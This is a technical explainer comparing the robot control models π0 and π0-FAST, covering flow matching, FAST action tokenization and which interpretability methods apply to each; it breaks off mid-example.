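# π0 and π0-FAST: what interpretability gains, and control loses, when a robot model outputs tokens

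## Two robot models built on one vision-language model

π0 and π0-FAST are neural networks that control robot arms. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose models for robots, announced π0 in October 2024 and followed it in January 2025 with the method behind π0-FAST. Both models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "bag the groceries", and produce commands for the robot's joints. Both grew out of PaliGemma, an open network with about 3 billion parameters that takes in images and text and writes text.

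π0 and π0-FAST differ in how they output motion. π0 uses a second, smaller network to produce a motion as real numbers, while π0-FAST produces it as a string of symbols, one after another, as a language model writes a sentence. Researchers developed many of their methods for looking inside neural networks on language models, and some of those methods need symbols at the output. Comparing the two robot models lets us ask how many of these methods become usable when motion is a string of symbols, and how much the symbols worsen control.

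### Learning by imitation

Roboticists call this kind of network a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Its builders start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The pretrained network inside the VLA is called its backbone. In most recordings, a person guides the robot through a task. Each moment of a recording pairs the camera images and the robot's joint angles with the command the robot received next, and a label gives the instruction in words.

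Training makes the recorded commands more probable. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, a paper on a later model from the same company, write the objective as maximizing the average of

log π(a | o, ℓ)

over the dataset. Here a stands for the recorded commands, o for the observations, ℓ for the instruction, and π for the probability that the model gives to those commands. Nothing in the formula refers to a folded shirt or a full grocery bag. The network improves its score by matching the demonstrator.

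If the robot always did the same thing in a given scene during data collection, a model trained on that data will often ignore the instruction there and repeat the usual behavior, as Ai and colleagues point out. This failure only shows when the instruction calls for something different. In their own data, "bussing" a table meant putting trash in the trash bin and dishes in the dish bin, so they tested their models on the reverse.

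A VLA usually predicts an action chunk, a short run of future commands that typically covers about one second. The number of values in a chunk depends on the robot and on its control frequency, the number of commands it receives per second. In one dataset that *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes, a robot arm that clears a table needs 7 values per command and runs at 20 commands per second (20 Hz), so a one-second chunk holds 140 values. In another, a two-arm robot that folds shirts needs 14 values per command at 50 Hz, which makes 700. Chunks keep the motion consistent from one step to the next. They also reduce compounding error, in which a small slip carries the robot into a situation that the demonstrations never covered, which makes the next prediction worse. The robot doesn't have to carry out the whole chunk. For example, π0.7 predicts 50 steps, and the robot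 carries out 15 or 25 of them before it switches to a new prediction.

### Inside the transformer

PaliGemma is a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, and most of the tools for looking inside it depend on a few of its parts. A transformer processes a sequence of positions, each holding either a token (a piece of text from a fixed vocabulary) or a small patch of an image. It first turns each token or patch into an embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through PaliGemma's 18 layers, and the vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state.

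Every layer has two steps. In the attention step, the model compares each position with the other positions it can access, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and gives the position a weighted mix of their information. This is how the word "cup" in an instruction can affect the processing of the image patches that show a cup, and vice versa. *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (Ud Din, Akram and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, gives the full formulas.

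The feed-forward step works on each position separately. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as a sum over neurons:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

The number fᵢ(x) is the activity of neuron i, and it changes with the input x. The vector wᵢ, called the neuron's value vector, is fixed after training. The neuron contributes wᵢ scaled by fᵢ(x). Both steps add their result to the incoming vector, so each position carries a running sum, called the residual stream, from the first layer to the last.

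At the end stands the output matrix, which has one row for every entry in the vocabulary. The network multiplies the last hidden state h by this matrix and so obtains one score per entry. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(uᵥ · h) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · h)

where uᵥ is the row for entry v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A language model picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs again for the next one. The word for this is autoregressive.

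Because every layer only adds to the running sum, hidden states from the middle of the network and value vectors have the same dimensions as the final h. A researcher can therefore multiply them by the output matrix too and see which vocabulary entries score highest, which is called vocabulary projection. It always returns a ranking, but experiments have to test whether the ranking means anything.

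### π0, π0-FAST and their successors

In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) built the first of the two models by adding a second set of transformer weights, the action expert, to PaliGemma. They chose PaliGemma partly because it was convenient and small enough for real-time control. The action expert has 300 million parameters, which brings the total to 3.3 billion, and it was trained from scratch. It produces motion by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into an action chunk in ten steps. Each chunk covers 50 time steps, and the action expert has one continuous-valued position for each. The paper calls these positions tokens, but they don't come from a vocabulary, so "action slots" is a safer name. The model was trained on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations on seven types of robot, plus public datasets, and it could control robots at up to 50 Hz in tasks such as folding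 laundry.

π0-FAST comes from Pertsch and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on π0. It has no action expert. A tokenizer called FAST compresses each chunk into a few dozen discrete symbols, and the backbone writes these action tokens itself, as it would write text. To make room for them, the team overwrote the least used entries of PaliGemma's vocabulary. Earlier VLAs had also written motions as tokens. The best-known is OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters that sorts each command value into one of 256 bins and gives every value a token of its own. Such schemes worked at low control frequencies and broke down at high ones, and FAST was meant to repair that. The team trained π0-FAST on the same mixture of robot data as π0, though with much less computing, one of several differences that complicate a comparison.

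Physical Intelligence released code and weights for both models on 4 February 2025. On the same day, Hugging Face's *π0 and π0-FAST* (2025) announced a version for LeRobot, an open robotics library. Physical Intelligence's repository, *openpi*, offers base versions of both models and versions adapted to DROID, a large dataset from real robots in many surroundings. DROID is also the name of the standard arm setup used with the dataset. The repository includes training recipes for LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The models can run on a single graphics card with more than 8 gigabytes of memory, so a university group could use them.

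In September 2025, the company added support for PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, for π0 and the newer π0.5 but not for π0-FAST. This matters for researchers who want to modify the model's internals. Häon and colleagues could overwrite neurons in OpenVLA, which runs in PyTorch, by attaching a small hook from outside, but for π0-FAST they had to change the feed-forward code itself.

Neither model is still the company's best. π0.5 appeared in April 2025 and π0.7 in April 2026. π0.7 has a 4-billion-parameter backbone from another model family, Gemma 3, and an 860-million-parameter action expert. Both successors generate actions by flow matching, as π0 does. π0.7 still uses FAST tokens to train its backbone, but its action expert produces the motion. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets customers adapt its latest models and run them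 over a hosted connection (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). An outside researcher who wants to study hidden states needs the weights, but the open repository has them only for π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. Of these, only π0-FAST moves a robot by outputting tokens.

### One vocabulary, or none

Häon and colleagues took the value vector of one neuron in π0-FAST, multiplied it by the output matrix and listed the ten vocabulary entries with the highest scores. "Slow" and "slowly" came first, and four of the other eight entries were action tokens, with numbers 1403 and 1327 the highest of the four. The model's vocabulary contains both words and action tokens, which represent fragments of motion, so one matrix can score both from the same vector. The researchers had searched for neurons with "slow" near the top, so the example shows that such mixtures exist but not how common they are. A person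 can look up token 1403 in the vocabulary but cannot tell from its number what the arm will do.

π0 has no counterpart for motion. Its action expert ends in a list of real numbers, so many for each time step, and a value of 0.42 for some joint is not an entry with a probability attached to it. There is nothing to rank. A researcher can still try to read words out of π0's backbone, since that part also descends from PaliGemma. The motion, though, takes shape in the action expert, and nobody trained a vocabulary for that.

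### Reading a model and intervening in it

Engineers of classical robots work from explicit models of geometry, forces and control, so when an arm goes wrong they can trace the fault through the equations. A VLA has no such equations. Häon and colleagues add that robots used to be certified for one task in one factory or warehouse, while the makers of VLAs hope their robots will behave well in unfamiliar places from the start. No list of tests can cover all of those places. Looking inside the network could provide some of what the equations did, if it showed that a robot was about to act out of habit and not on the instruction, or which part of the network led it to drop a glass.

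Interpretability tools are of two kinds. Some read hidden states or weights, without changing them, to find what information they contain. These include vocabulary projection and probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to recover some fact from a hidden state. Other tools intervene by changing something inside the network during a run and measuring the effect on the output.

Activation patching is the standard intervention. Researchers run the model on a clean input and again on a corrupted one, for example with "left" changed to "right" in the instruction, and store the hidden states. Then they repeat the corrupted run, but at one chosen layer they paste in the hidden state from the clean run. If the output moves back toward the clean result, that hidden state carried information on which the behavior depends. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models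 Understand Instructions?*, express the effect as a difference between two scores:

effect at layer ℓ = M(corrupted run with the clean state at ℓ) − M(corrupted run)

M can be any number computed from the output. In the study, M is the error between the predicted motion and a recorded demonstration.

The distinction matters because a network can contain information that plays no part in what it does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of the internal mechanisms of VLAs, gives an example. Its probes could decode grounding, the link between the words of an instruction and the things in the scene, with over 99% success. The study locates the problem later, in the pathway that produces the actions, so someone who used only the probes would have missed it.

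The opposite error can also occur. Wulff and Cangelosi studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from the chip maker Nvidia, on recorded LIBERO demonstrations. In GR00T, reversing a direction word in the instruction had some of the largest effects on the predicted motion, according to a fast estimate of what patching would show. Yet the overall geometry of the hidden states changed comparatively little between the original and altered instructions. A researcher who looked only at that geometry would have missed some of the most influential words. This mismatch did not appear clearly in π0.5. The measurements also show only that the words influence the motion, not whether the model interprets them correctly.

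Interventions need controls, since a large enough disturbance anywhere in a network may change the output. Häon and colleagues had found words such as "slow" among the action tokens by reading, but they say this does not prove a causal link between the concept and the robot's behavior. They then tried steering, setting the activity of six neurons chosen for their words to a fixed high value while π0-FAST controlled a real arm. For comparison, they did the same with six randomly picked neurons, and in other runs they left the neurons alone and put the word "low" or "slow" into the instruction. A change in the arm's height or speed could count as evidence about the chosen neurons only when compared with these other runs.

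## How π0 turns noise into motion

For each action chunk, the backbone processes the images and the instruction once. The action expert then runs ten times, each time using the backbone's results to correct the noise a little.

### The inputs

π0 receives two or three camera images, depending on the robot. An image encoder turns each of them into 256 vectors, according to Tensor Auto's *Source code for opentau.policies.pi0.paligemma_with_expert* (2026), a version of the model that another company wrote in PyTorch. The backbone processes these vectors together with the tokens of the instruction. Physical Intelligence's released code leaves room for three images and 48 instruction tokens, which makes 816 positions, and a mask hides the ones that stay empty.

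The robot's joint angles go to the action expert, where a linear map turns them into the vector for one position. After that position come the 50 action slots. A slot begins with random noise where the command should be, and its content changes with every correction. The action expert therefore needs a further input, a number τ that runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished motion). The vector that enters the transformer at each slot is

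W₃ · swish(W₂ · [W₁a, φ(τ)])

where a is the slot's current noisy command, φ(τ) is a vector of sines and cosines that encodes τ, the brackets join two vectors into one, and swish is a smooth nonlinear function. The three matrices come from training. In the code, the corresponding variable has the name "time", and *pi0 codebase thoughts* (2025), a programmer's commentary, warns that it has nothing to do with the time steps of the motion.

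### How the backbone reaches the action expert

Black and colleagues found that giving the action expert its own weights worked better than using a single shared set. The expert has 18 layers, like the backbone, but its hidden states are half as wide (1,024 numbers instead of 2,048) and each layer has a quarter as many feed-forward neurons (4,096 instead of 16,384). The team made it small because it has to run ten times per prediction.

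The two sets of weights interact only in the attention step. There, each position computes a query, a key and a value from its hidden state. (These attention values are unrelated to the value vectors of neurons.) The weight that slot i gives to position j depends on how well the slot's query q matches the position's key k:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / 16) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / 16)

The slot then receives the sum of all the attention values, each multiplied by its weight. Keys and values have 256 numbers in both the backbone and the action expert, so a slot can compare its query with an image patch's key in the same way as with another slot's. The scores are divided by 16, the square root of 256, to keep them in a moderate range. Each layer does this in eight parallel attention heads, which use different queries but share the same keys and values. The paper's appendix gives 18 heads, but the code has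 eight. Afterwards, the backbone and the action expert each apply their own feed-forward step.

A mask limits which positions can attend to which:

| Position | Attends to |
|---|---|
| Images and instruction | Images and instruction |
| Joint angles | Images, instruction and joint angles |
| Action slots | Images, instruction, joint angles and all 50 action slots |

The model therefore doesn't write the commands one after another, which lets the first command in the chunk depend on the fiftieth. Black and colleagues kept the images and the instruction from attending to the later positions because PaliGemma had not been pretrained on joint angles or actions, and they wanted to disturb it as little as possible.

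The mask also saves computation. Nothing in the backbone depends on the noise, so the program calculates the backbone's keys and values once, stores them and reuses them in all ten corrections. Images and words can affect the motion only through these stored keys and values, which is convenient for an analyst. At each layer, a backbone position passes on 512 numbers, 256 for the key and 256 for the value. Replacing the stored numbers for the word "left" at all 18 layers would replace everything the action expert receives from that position. However, other positions may have picked up information about the word earlier in the backbone, and they would still pass it on.

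### Training the network on a velocity

To make one training example, the program takes a recorded chunk A, draws random noise ε of the same size, picks a value of τ and mixes the two:

X(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

If τ rises from 0 to 1, X moves in a straight line from the noise to the recorded chunk, and its velocity along that line is A − ε. The network receives the mixture X(τ), the value of τ and the observation o, which here includes the instruction and the joint angles. It outputs an estimate v of the velocity. The loss is the squared error, averaged over recordings, noise draws and values of τ:

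L = E ‖v(X(τ), o) − (A − ε)‖²

Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, which doesn't fit their own procedure for generating motion from τ = 0 to τ = 1, because it would drive the numbers away from A. The released code also uses ε − A, but it puts the noise at 1 and the finished motion at 0, and takes negative steps. *Noise schedules considered harmful* (2024), an essay on diffusion models, explains that diffusion research usually puts the noise at 1 and flow matching usually puts it at 0. The π0 paper seems to have combined a formula from one convention with a procedure from the other.

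Early papers on flow matching drew τ uniformly during training, but π0's training favors noisy mixtures, with about 65% of draws below 0.5. When τ is close to 0, the mixture contains almost no information about A, so the network can do no better than predict the average of the recorded chunks that fit the observation. Black and colleagues suspect that predicting the average is harder for a robot than for an image generator. They suggest that a text label allows a wide range of pictures, whose average is easy to learn, while camera images and joint angles narrow down the right motion much more.

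### From noise to a motion in ten steps

To generate a motion, the program fills the 50 slots with fresh noise and repeats one update ten times:

X(τ + 0.1) = X(τ) + 0.1 · v(X(τ), o)

This is Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a velocity numerically. For example, if one number in the chunk starts as noise at −0.4 and its correct value is 0.8, the ideal velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2, so each step adds 0.12. The number goes from −0.4 to −0.28, then to −0.16, and reaches 0.8 after the tenth step. With the sign as printed in the paper, it would end at −1.6. The result is still on a normalized scale, and Hugging Face's *π₀ (Pi0) (LeRobot)* shows that the conversion to robot commands happens outside the network.

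The method helps when demonstrators did different things in the same situation. If every situation had a single right command, a network could predict it directly. But suppose half of the demonstrators turned a joint to 0.8 and the other half to −0.8, perhaps to pass an obstacle on opposite sides. A network trained with a squared-error loss to predict the command directly would learn the average, 0, and the robot would hit the obstacle.

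Flow matching avoids this because the noisy number itself becomes a clue. At any step, the formula X(τ) + (1 − τ)v gives the final value that the current velocity points to. For an ideal network and a starting noise of 0.4, the numbers develop as follows:

| τ | Noisy value X | Final value implied by the velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
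| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

At first the velocity points toward the average. As the noise decreases, a positive number becomes stronger evidence that the motion ends at 0.8, and the number reaches 0.8 at the tenth step. A start at −0.4 would end at −0.8. In this example, the noise alone determines which side of the obstacle the robot passes, but a researcher who looked only at the first velocity would find no preference for either side.

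### What there is to read

For every chunk, the action expert produces a hidden state for each of 50 slots, at each of 18 layers, in each of 10 denoising steps. That is 9,000 hidden states of 1,024 numbers each. A language model has one hidden state for each position and layer, but the action expert has ten, so a researcher also has to choose a denoising step. In the obstacle example, the ideal velocity was still close to the average at τ = 0.2 but had settled on one side at τ = 0.8. A probe trained on hidden states from one step may therefore fail on those from another. The backbone doesn't have this problem because its hidden states are the same in all ten steps.

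The noise also complicates experiments, because π0 will usually produce two different chunks from the same images and instruction. Someone who replaces "left" with "right" and compares the motions needs to use the same noise in both runs, or the noise could cause the difference. Even then, one noise sample shows the word's effect for that sample only, so the experiment needs many samples. The noise never enters the backbone, so any difference between two runs on the same inputs must arise in the action expert.

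At the end of the action expert, a linear map turns the 1,024 numbers at each slot into a velocity for each joint. The released code provides 32 outputs per slot, more than a single arm needs, so that one network fits different robots. The action expert's design is based on the language model Gemma, which normally has an output matrix for its whole vocabulary. In the PyTorch version, Tensor Auto deleted that matrix from the action expert because the expert's "output never flows through a token head". The matrix would have had about 263 million parameters, almost as many as the rest of the action expert. The sampler returns a chunk without its probability, which would take extra computation to obtain.

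After every denoising step, a researcher can use the last linear map and the formula for the implied final value to calculate where each joint is heading. The results are physical quantities rather than words, so they show how far the arm will move more directly than a list of tokens does. They don't show why the arm will move there, or whether the instruction influenced the movement.

The robots execute only some of the 50 commands in each chunk. Black and colleagues had their 20 Hz arms execute 16 commands before the next prediction, and their 50 Hz robots execute 25. They also tried blending overlapping chunks, but this made the robots perform worse. An analyst who measures an intervention's effect over the whole chunk therefore includes 25 or 34 commands, depending on the robot, that would never have been executed. The effect on the executed commands can be larger or smaller than the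 average over the chunk.

### The end of the backbone has no effect on the motion

Some of the backbone's last computations have no effect on π0's actions. At layer 18, the last layer, the slots take in keys and values for the images and the instruction, which the backbone computes from its hidden states after layer 17. Anything the backbone computes after those keys and values could affect only a text output, which π0 doesn't use.

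The following parts of the backbone therefore receive no training signal from the flow-matching loss:

- the queries of layer 18
- the map that returns the result of attention to the residual stream in layer 18
- the whole feed-forward step of layer 18, with its 16,384 neurons
- the normalization after layer 18

Together they contain about 109 million weights, between 3 and 4% of the backbone. The released code confirms the derivation. Its training function runs both parts of the network and computes the loss only from the outputs at the 50 action slots. It assigns the backbone's final output to a variable but never uses it. When the robot is running, the program keeps the backbone's keys and values and discards that output. All earlier layers do receive a training signal, because their results feed into later keys and values.

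The unused weights should still be close to PaliGemma's, because only weight decay, a slight shrinking that some training methods apply to all weights, could have changed them. Their inputs have changed, though, because robot training altered the 17 layers before them. Finding clear English words in the value vectors of layer 18 would be evidence about PaliGemma, not about what robot training preserved.

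PaliGemma uses one vocabulary matrix both to embed incoming tokens and to score outgoing ones, but π0's training uses it only for embedding. The rows for words in the instructions receive gradients, though no part of the loss trains the matrix to rank words correctly at the output. A researcher who uses the matrix to read words from π0's backbone is therefore relying on scores that robot training didn't supervise.

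The training code also affects which weights change when a user adapts π0 to new data. By default, Physical Intelligence's code updates both the backbone and the action expert. Tensor Auto's default settings freeze the whole backbone, so any difference from the starting model must lie outside it.

The unused part of the network provides a control with a known result for intervention experiments. Häon and colleagues changed the motion of π0-FAST by overwriting feed-forward neurons. In π0, overwriting feed-forward neurons in the backbone's last layer cannot change the motion. If the motion does change while the noise is held fixed, the experimenter's code contains an error.

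## How π0-FAST writes motion as tokens

π0-FAST uses the part of the backbone that π0 leaves idle. Its last layer and the output matrix score every entry in the vocabulary, and the entries that the model picks are the robot's motion in compressed form. The compression comes from FAST, a short program that contains no neural network. FAST determines what an action token stands for, and so what a researcher could hope to read from one.

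### Why one token per value fails

OpenVLA uses binning, which divides the range of each command value into 256 equal intervals and writes the value as one token, the number of the interval it falls in. A chunk with H time steps and D values per step becomes H × D tokens, or 700 for one second of shirt folding.

At high control frequencies, the token sequence is repetitive as well as long. Suppose that the commands are joint positions on a scale from −1 to 1 and that a joint moves by 0.2 in one second. Each interval is about 0.008 wide. At 5 Hz, successive commands differ by 0.04, or about five intervals. At 50 Hz they differ by 0.004, or about half an interval, so about every second token for that joint repeats the one before. A network trained to predict the next token can then get many of them right by copying the joint's previous token. Pertsch and colleagues explain that the learning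 signal from a token depends on how much information it adds to the tokens before it. For a smooth motion, this amount approaches zero as the control frequency rises.

They demonstrated the effect on artificial data. A small transformer received four random points and had to output the smooth curve through them (a cubic spline), one binned value after another. The team varied only the number of values per curve, from 25 to 800. The predictions were good at low numbers, but the error rose steeply as the number grew, until the network repeated the first value along the whole curve. The curves had not become more complicated. When the team compressed them with the cosine transform that FAST uses, the error stayed low at every sampling rate.

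Robot experiments confirmed this. VLAs trained with binning made no progress on clearing a table at 20 Hz or folding T-shirts at 50 Hz. Earlier, OpenVLA had similarly worked well on two low-frequency datasets but struggled to fit DROID.

### From commands to whole numbers

FAST first rescales each dimension of the command so that the 1st percentile of the training data becomes −1 and the 99th becomes 1. This puts robots with different ranges on one scale. Using percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum keeps a few extreme commands from stretching the scale.

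The next step is the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress images. It rewrites the H values of one joint as H coefficients, one for each of H cosine waves:

Cₖ = sₖ Σₜ aₜ cos(πk(2t + 1) / 2H)

Here aₜ is the command at time step t, which runs from 0 to H − 1, and k is the frequency. The factor sₖ is √(1/H) for k = 0 and √(2/H) otherwise. C₀ is proportional to the joint's average value over the chunk. C₁ mostly reflects a steady change from beginning to end, and the higher coefficients capture quicker changes. FAST multiplies every coefficient by 10 and rounds it to a whole number. In a smooth motion, most high-frequency coefficients are small enough to round to zero.

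As an example, take a chunk of only four time steps in which an arm joint moves through 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 while the gripper stays at 1:

| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, coefficient | 0.80 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Arm, times 10 and rounded | 8 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gripper, coefficient | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gripper, times 10 and rounded | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reversing the transform turns the arm's 8, −6, 0, 0 back into about 0.01, 0.24, 0.56 and 0.79. The gripper comes back exactly.

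After the rescaling, rounding is the only step that loses information. It changes each coefficient by at most 0.05. The transform preserves the sum of squares, so the root-mean-square error of the commands is also at most 0.05. For the arm in the example, this error is about 0.03.

Whether errors of this size matter is less clear. Pertsch and colleagues describe the errors of FAST and binning as comparable. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two on held-out LIBERO demonstrations in *ReAT* and found that FAST's squared error was roughly fifty times larger. FAST still reproduced about 99% of the variation in the commands, and it used 44 tokens where binning used 224. Small errors can also add up, because a LIBERO command is a change in position rather than a position. In *ActionCodec2*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) encoded demonstrations with FAST, decoded them and replayed the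 result in the simulator. Each command was accurate to within 1 mm, but the arm drifted by about 40 mm per episode, and 90% of the replays succeeded, compared with 100% for the original recordings. *ReAT* and *ActionCodec2* both propose tokenizers that compete with FAST. A replay is also a harsher test than normal operation, in which the robot receives new camera images after every chunk and can correct its course.

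### From whole numbers to tokens

FAST then arranges the whole numbers in a single list, starting with the lowest frequency of every joint, then the next frequency of every joint, and so on. The example becomes

8, 20, −6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

Pertsch and colleagues put low frequencies first, instead of finishing one joint before starting the next, because the robot then moved more stably. The model therefore generates the overall shape of the motion before the detail. If we keep only the first two numbers of the example, the arm stays at its average position of 0.4 and the gripper stays at 1. The third number adds the arm's movement. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, the first five FAST tokens of a chunk were enough for a reasonable reconstruction.

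The list still has one number for every value in the chunk. Byte-pair encoding, which language models use to divide text into tokens, shortens it. The method starts with a separate symbol for each whole number. It then finds the pair of neighboring symbols that occurs most often in the training data, replaces that pair with a new symbol, and repeats this until the vocabulary has 1,024 entries. The encoding loses no information, because every symbol expands back into a fixed list of numbers.

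Suppose that 8 and 20 often occur next to each other in the training data, and so do runs of five zeros. (These merges are only illustrative and don't come from the released vocabulary.) The example then takes three tokens instead of eight:

[8, 20], [−6], [0, 0, 0, 0, 0]

The first token holds one coefficient for the arm and one for the gripper, so it is hard to attribute to one joint. A token's meaning also depends on its position. The token [−6] describes the arm here because two coefficients come before it. After three coefficients, it would describe the gripper. The FAST vocabulary therefore shows which numbers a token contains, but the joints and frequencies they belong to depend on all the tokens before it.

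Similar motions can also have dissimilar tokens. If the gripper's coefficient were 19, the merged token [8, 20] would no longer fit, and the encoder would need another merged token or two separate ones. In a single-chunk example from *X-Tokenizer* (2026), adding a little noise to the commands didn't change how the chunk was divided into tokens, but adding more did, and it caused many insertions and deletions.

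For one-second chunks, Pertsch and colleagues report these average token counts:

| Dataset | Values per command | Frequency | Binning | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | 7 | 5 Hz | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 Hz | 105 | 29 |
| Table clearing | 7 | 20 Hz | 140 | 28 |
| Shirt folding | 14 | 50 Hz | 700 | 53 |

FAST needs roughly 30 tokens per arm in most of these datasets, largely regardless of the control frequency. Recording the same smooth motion at a higher frequency adds coefficients, but nearly all of the new ones are zero, and byte-pair encoding packs the zeros into a few tokens. More complicated bodies need more tokens. *FASTer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 150 to 200 for two seconds of whole-body motion.

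Pertsch and colleagues tested how much byte-pair encoding contributes by training policies without it for table clearing and shirt folding. These policies did worse than those trained with the full method but better than those trained with binning. Shorter sequences can't explain the advantage over binning, because without the merges a chunk has as many tokens as with binning (140 or 700, depending on the task). The cosine transform helps by itself, probably because it concentrates the information in a few tokens that the network can't predict by copying. The team attributes the worse results without byte-pair encoding to the many repeated zeros, which dilute the learning signal and slow the model down.

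The team also trained a neural network to compress chunks in place of the cosine transform. It too worked much better than binning, but less well than FAST on some of the dexterous tasks. FAST tokens considerably improved OpenVLA's performance at folding T-shirts, so the benefit doesn't depend on PaliGemma.

### One tokenizer for many robots

Byte-pair encoding learns its vocabulary from training data, which would mean a new vocabulary for every robot. To avoid this, the team trained a universal version, FAST+, on about a million one-second chunks from one-armed, two-armed and mobile robots. Much of the data appears in several forms, such as joint angles and gripper positions. FAST+ at least halved the number of tokens on datasets outside this collection, including some from humanoids, dexterous hands and cars, but those tests measured only compression. Policies trained with FAST+ did about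 as well as policies with a vocabulary made for their own dataset. However, the collection included data from the evaluation tasks, so this comparison is weaker evidence of how well FAST+ would work on new robots.

Pertsch and colleagues recommend one-second chunks and percentile scaling for FAST+. Users can also train their own vocabulary in seconds or minutes. The released code for π0-FAST loads FAST+ by default. The released version of FAST+ has 2,048 symbols, twice as many as the vocabularies for single datasets, which is large enough to include the action token numbered 1403 that Häon and colleagues found.

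The action tokens also need places in PaliGemma's vocabulary. The code skips the last 128 entries, which PaliGemma uses for special purposes, and assigns the action tokens backward from there. Token 0 takes the 129th entry from the end and token 1403 takes the 1,532nd. Each action token takes over the old entry's row in the vocabulary matrix, and robot training then changes that row.

### How the model writes a chunk

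π0-FAST receives the camera images and a line of text. The text contains the instruction and the robot's joint angles, which the code sorts into 256 intervals and writes as ordinary numbers. Binning does no harm here, because the model only has to read these numbers and doesn't have to predict them. In training, the recorded answer follows. It consists of the word "Action", the action tokens, a vertical bar and a marker for the end of the text.

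All positions in the images and the input text can attend to one another. An action token can attend to the whole input and to earlier action tokens, but not to later ones. The training loss is the same as for a language model:

L = −Σᵢ log p(Tᵢ | T₁, …, Tᵢ₋₁, o, ℓ)

where Tᵢ is the i-th token of the recorded answer, o stands for the images and joint angles, and ℓ for the instruction. The images and the input text don't contribute to the loss. Unlike π0's flow-matching loss, this one trains the whole backbone, including the feed-forward neurons of the last layer, and it directly trains the output matrix to rank action tokens.

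When the robot is running, the model produces the answer itself, one token at a time, until it reaches the end marker. Pertsch and colleagues mostly had it pick the most probable token. For the two-armed robots, they divided the scores by 0.7 before the softmax and drew a token at random from the resulting probabilities. Some demonstrations for these robots began with the arms hovering in their starting position, and a little randomness helped the model move the arms out of it.

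If half of the demonstrators passed the obstacle from the previous section on the left and half on the right, π0-FAST can assign about half of the probability to a token for each side. Every later token then depends on which one is chosen. The split is visible in the probabilities before that choice, whereas π0's choice depends on the noise and emerges over several denoising steps.

If the model always picks the most probable token, the same input should give the same chunk, so an experimenter has no noise to hold fixed. This applies only within one version of the software. When LeRobot (2025) rewrote π0-FAST in PyTorch, the new version did not always produce the same tokens as the original for the same input. Anyone comparing results across the two versions should first check that both give the same output on unaltered inputs.

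### From tokens back to commands

To decode a finished sequence, the program expands each token into its list of whole numbers, joins the lists and arranges the result in a table with one row per frequency and one column per joint. It then divides by 10, reverses the cosine transform in each column and undoes the percentile scaling. The tokens don't encode the table's shape, so the user has to supply the number of time steps and joints.

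Every coefficient affects the whole chunk. If the model in the example wrote −5 instead of −6, all four commands would change, and the arm would move through 0.07, 0.26, 0.54 and 0.73. With binning, a wrong token changes one value at one time step. FAST has no token for a single command, such as the third, and the robot cannot begin the motion until the model has written the last token, because even the first command depends on all the coefficients.

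### Sequences that don't fit

The chunk in the example needs exactly eight coefficients. If the model ends with a token for four zeros instead of five, it has written only seven, which do not fill a table of four rows and two columns. Nothing in the training loss or sampling enforces the right total, so the model has to learn from examples how many coefficients each token contains and when to stop. In *OAT*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) contrast this with ordinary text, where a sentence remains valid however many letters its tokens contain.

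The released code catches the error, prints a message and replaces all the coefficients with zeros. These decode to a chunk of zeros on the normalized scale, where zero is the midpoint between the 1st and 99th percentiles of each command value. In the DROID setup, the model controls the arm by joint velocities and the gripper by position, so this would roughly stop the arm but set the gripper halfway between open and closed. On a robot that takes absolute joint positions, zeros could send the arm toward the middle of its range.

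The check covers only the number of coefficients, so a wrong token that expands to the right number triggers no message. Researchers who intervene in the model also need to watch for these messages, because an intervention that disrupts the token count may stop the arm, which could look like a successful attempt to slow it down.

Zhan and colleagues measured how often a policy with FAST tokens made this mistake. They trained the policy on 90 demonstrations of stacking buckets and tested it on 300 situations from held-out recordings. Each chunk needed 112 coefficients. The tokenizer decoded all 300 recorded chunks correctly, so the encoding was sound. But 251 of the 300 sequences the policy wrote had the wrong number of coefficients, even when it always picked the most probable token, and 263 did with random sampling. This policy had only four transformer layers, no pretraining on images or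 text, and data from a single task. π0-FAST is much larger, trained on far more data, and can fold laundry, which would hardly be possible if most of its chunks failed to decode. The experiment shows that a FAST policy can fail this way very often, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the rate for π0-FAST.

The simplest repair is to add zeros to a list that is too short and cut off one that is too long, as LeRobot's PyTorch version does. Liu, Han and colleagues consider this dangerous because one missing coefficient shifts all the later ones, so numbers meant for one joint end up at another. They would rather have the robot do nothing. *ActionCodec* (2026) describes the repair as an improvement that makes FAST more usable early in training, and notes that it leaves valid sequences unchanged.

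The example suggests that the outcome depends on where the error occurs. If the last token has four zeros instead of five, adding a zero restores the intended motion exactly. But if the model writes [8] at the beginning instead of [8, 20], the repaired list is

8, −6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

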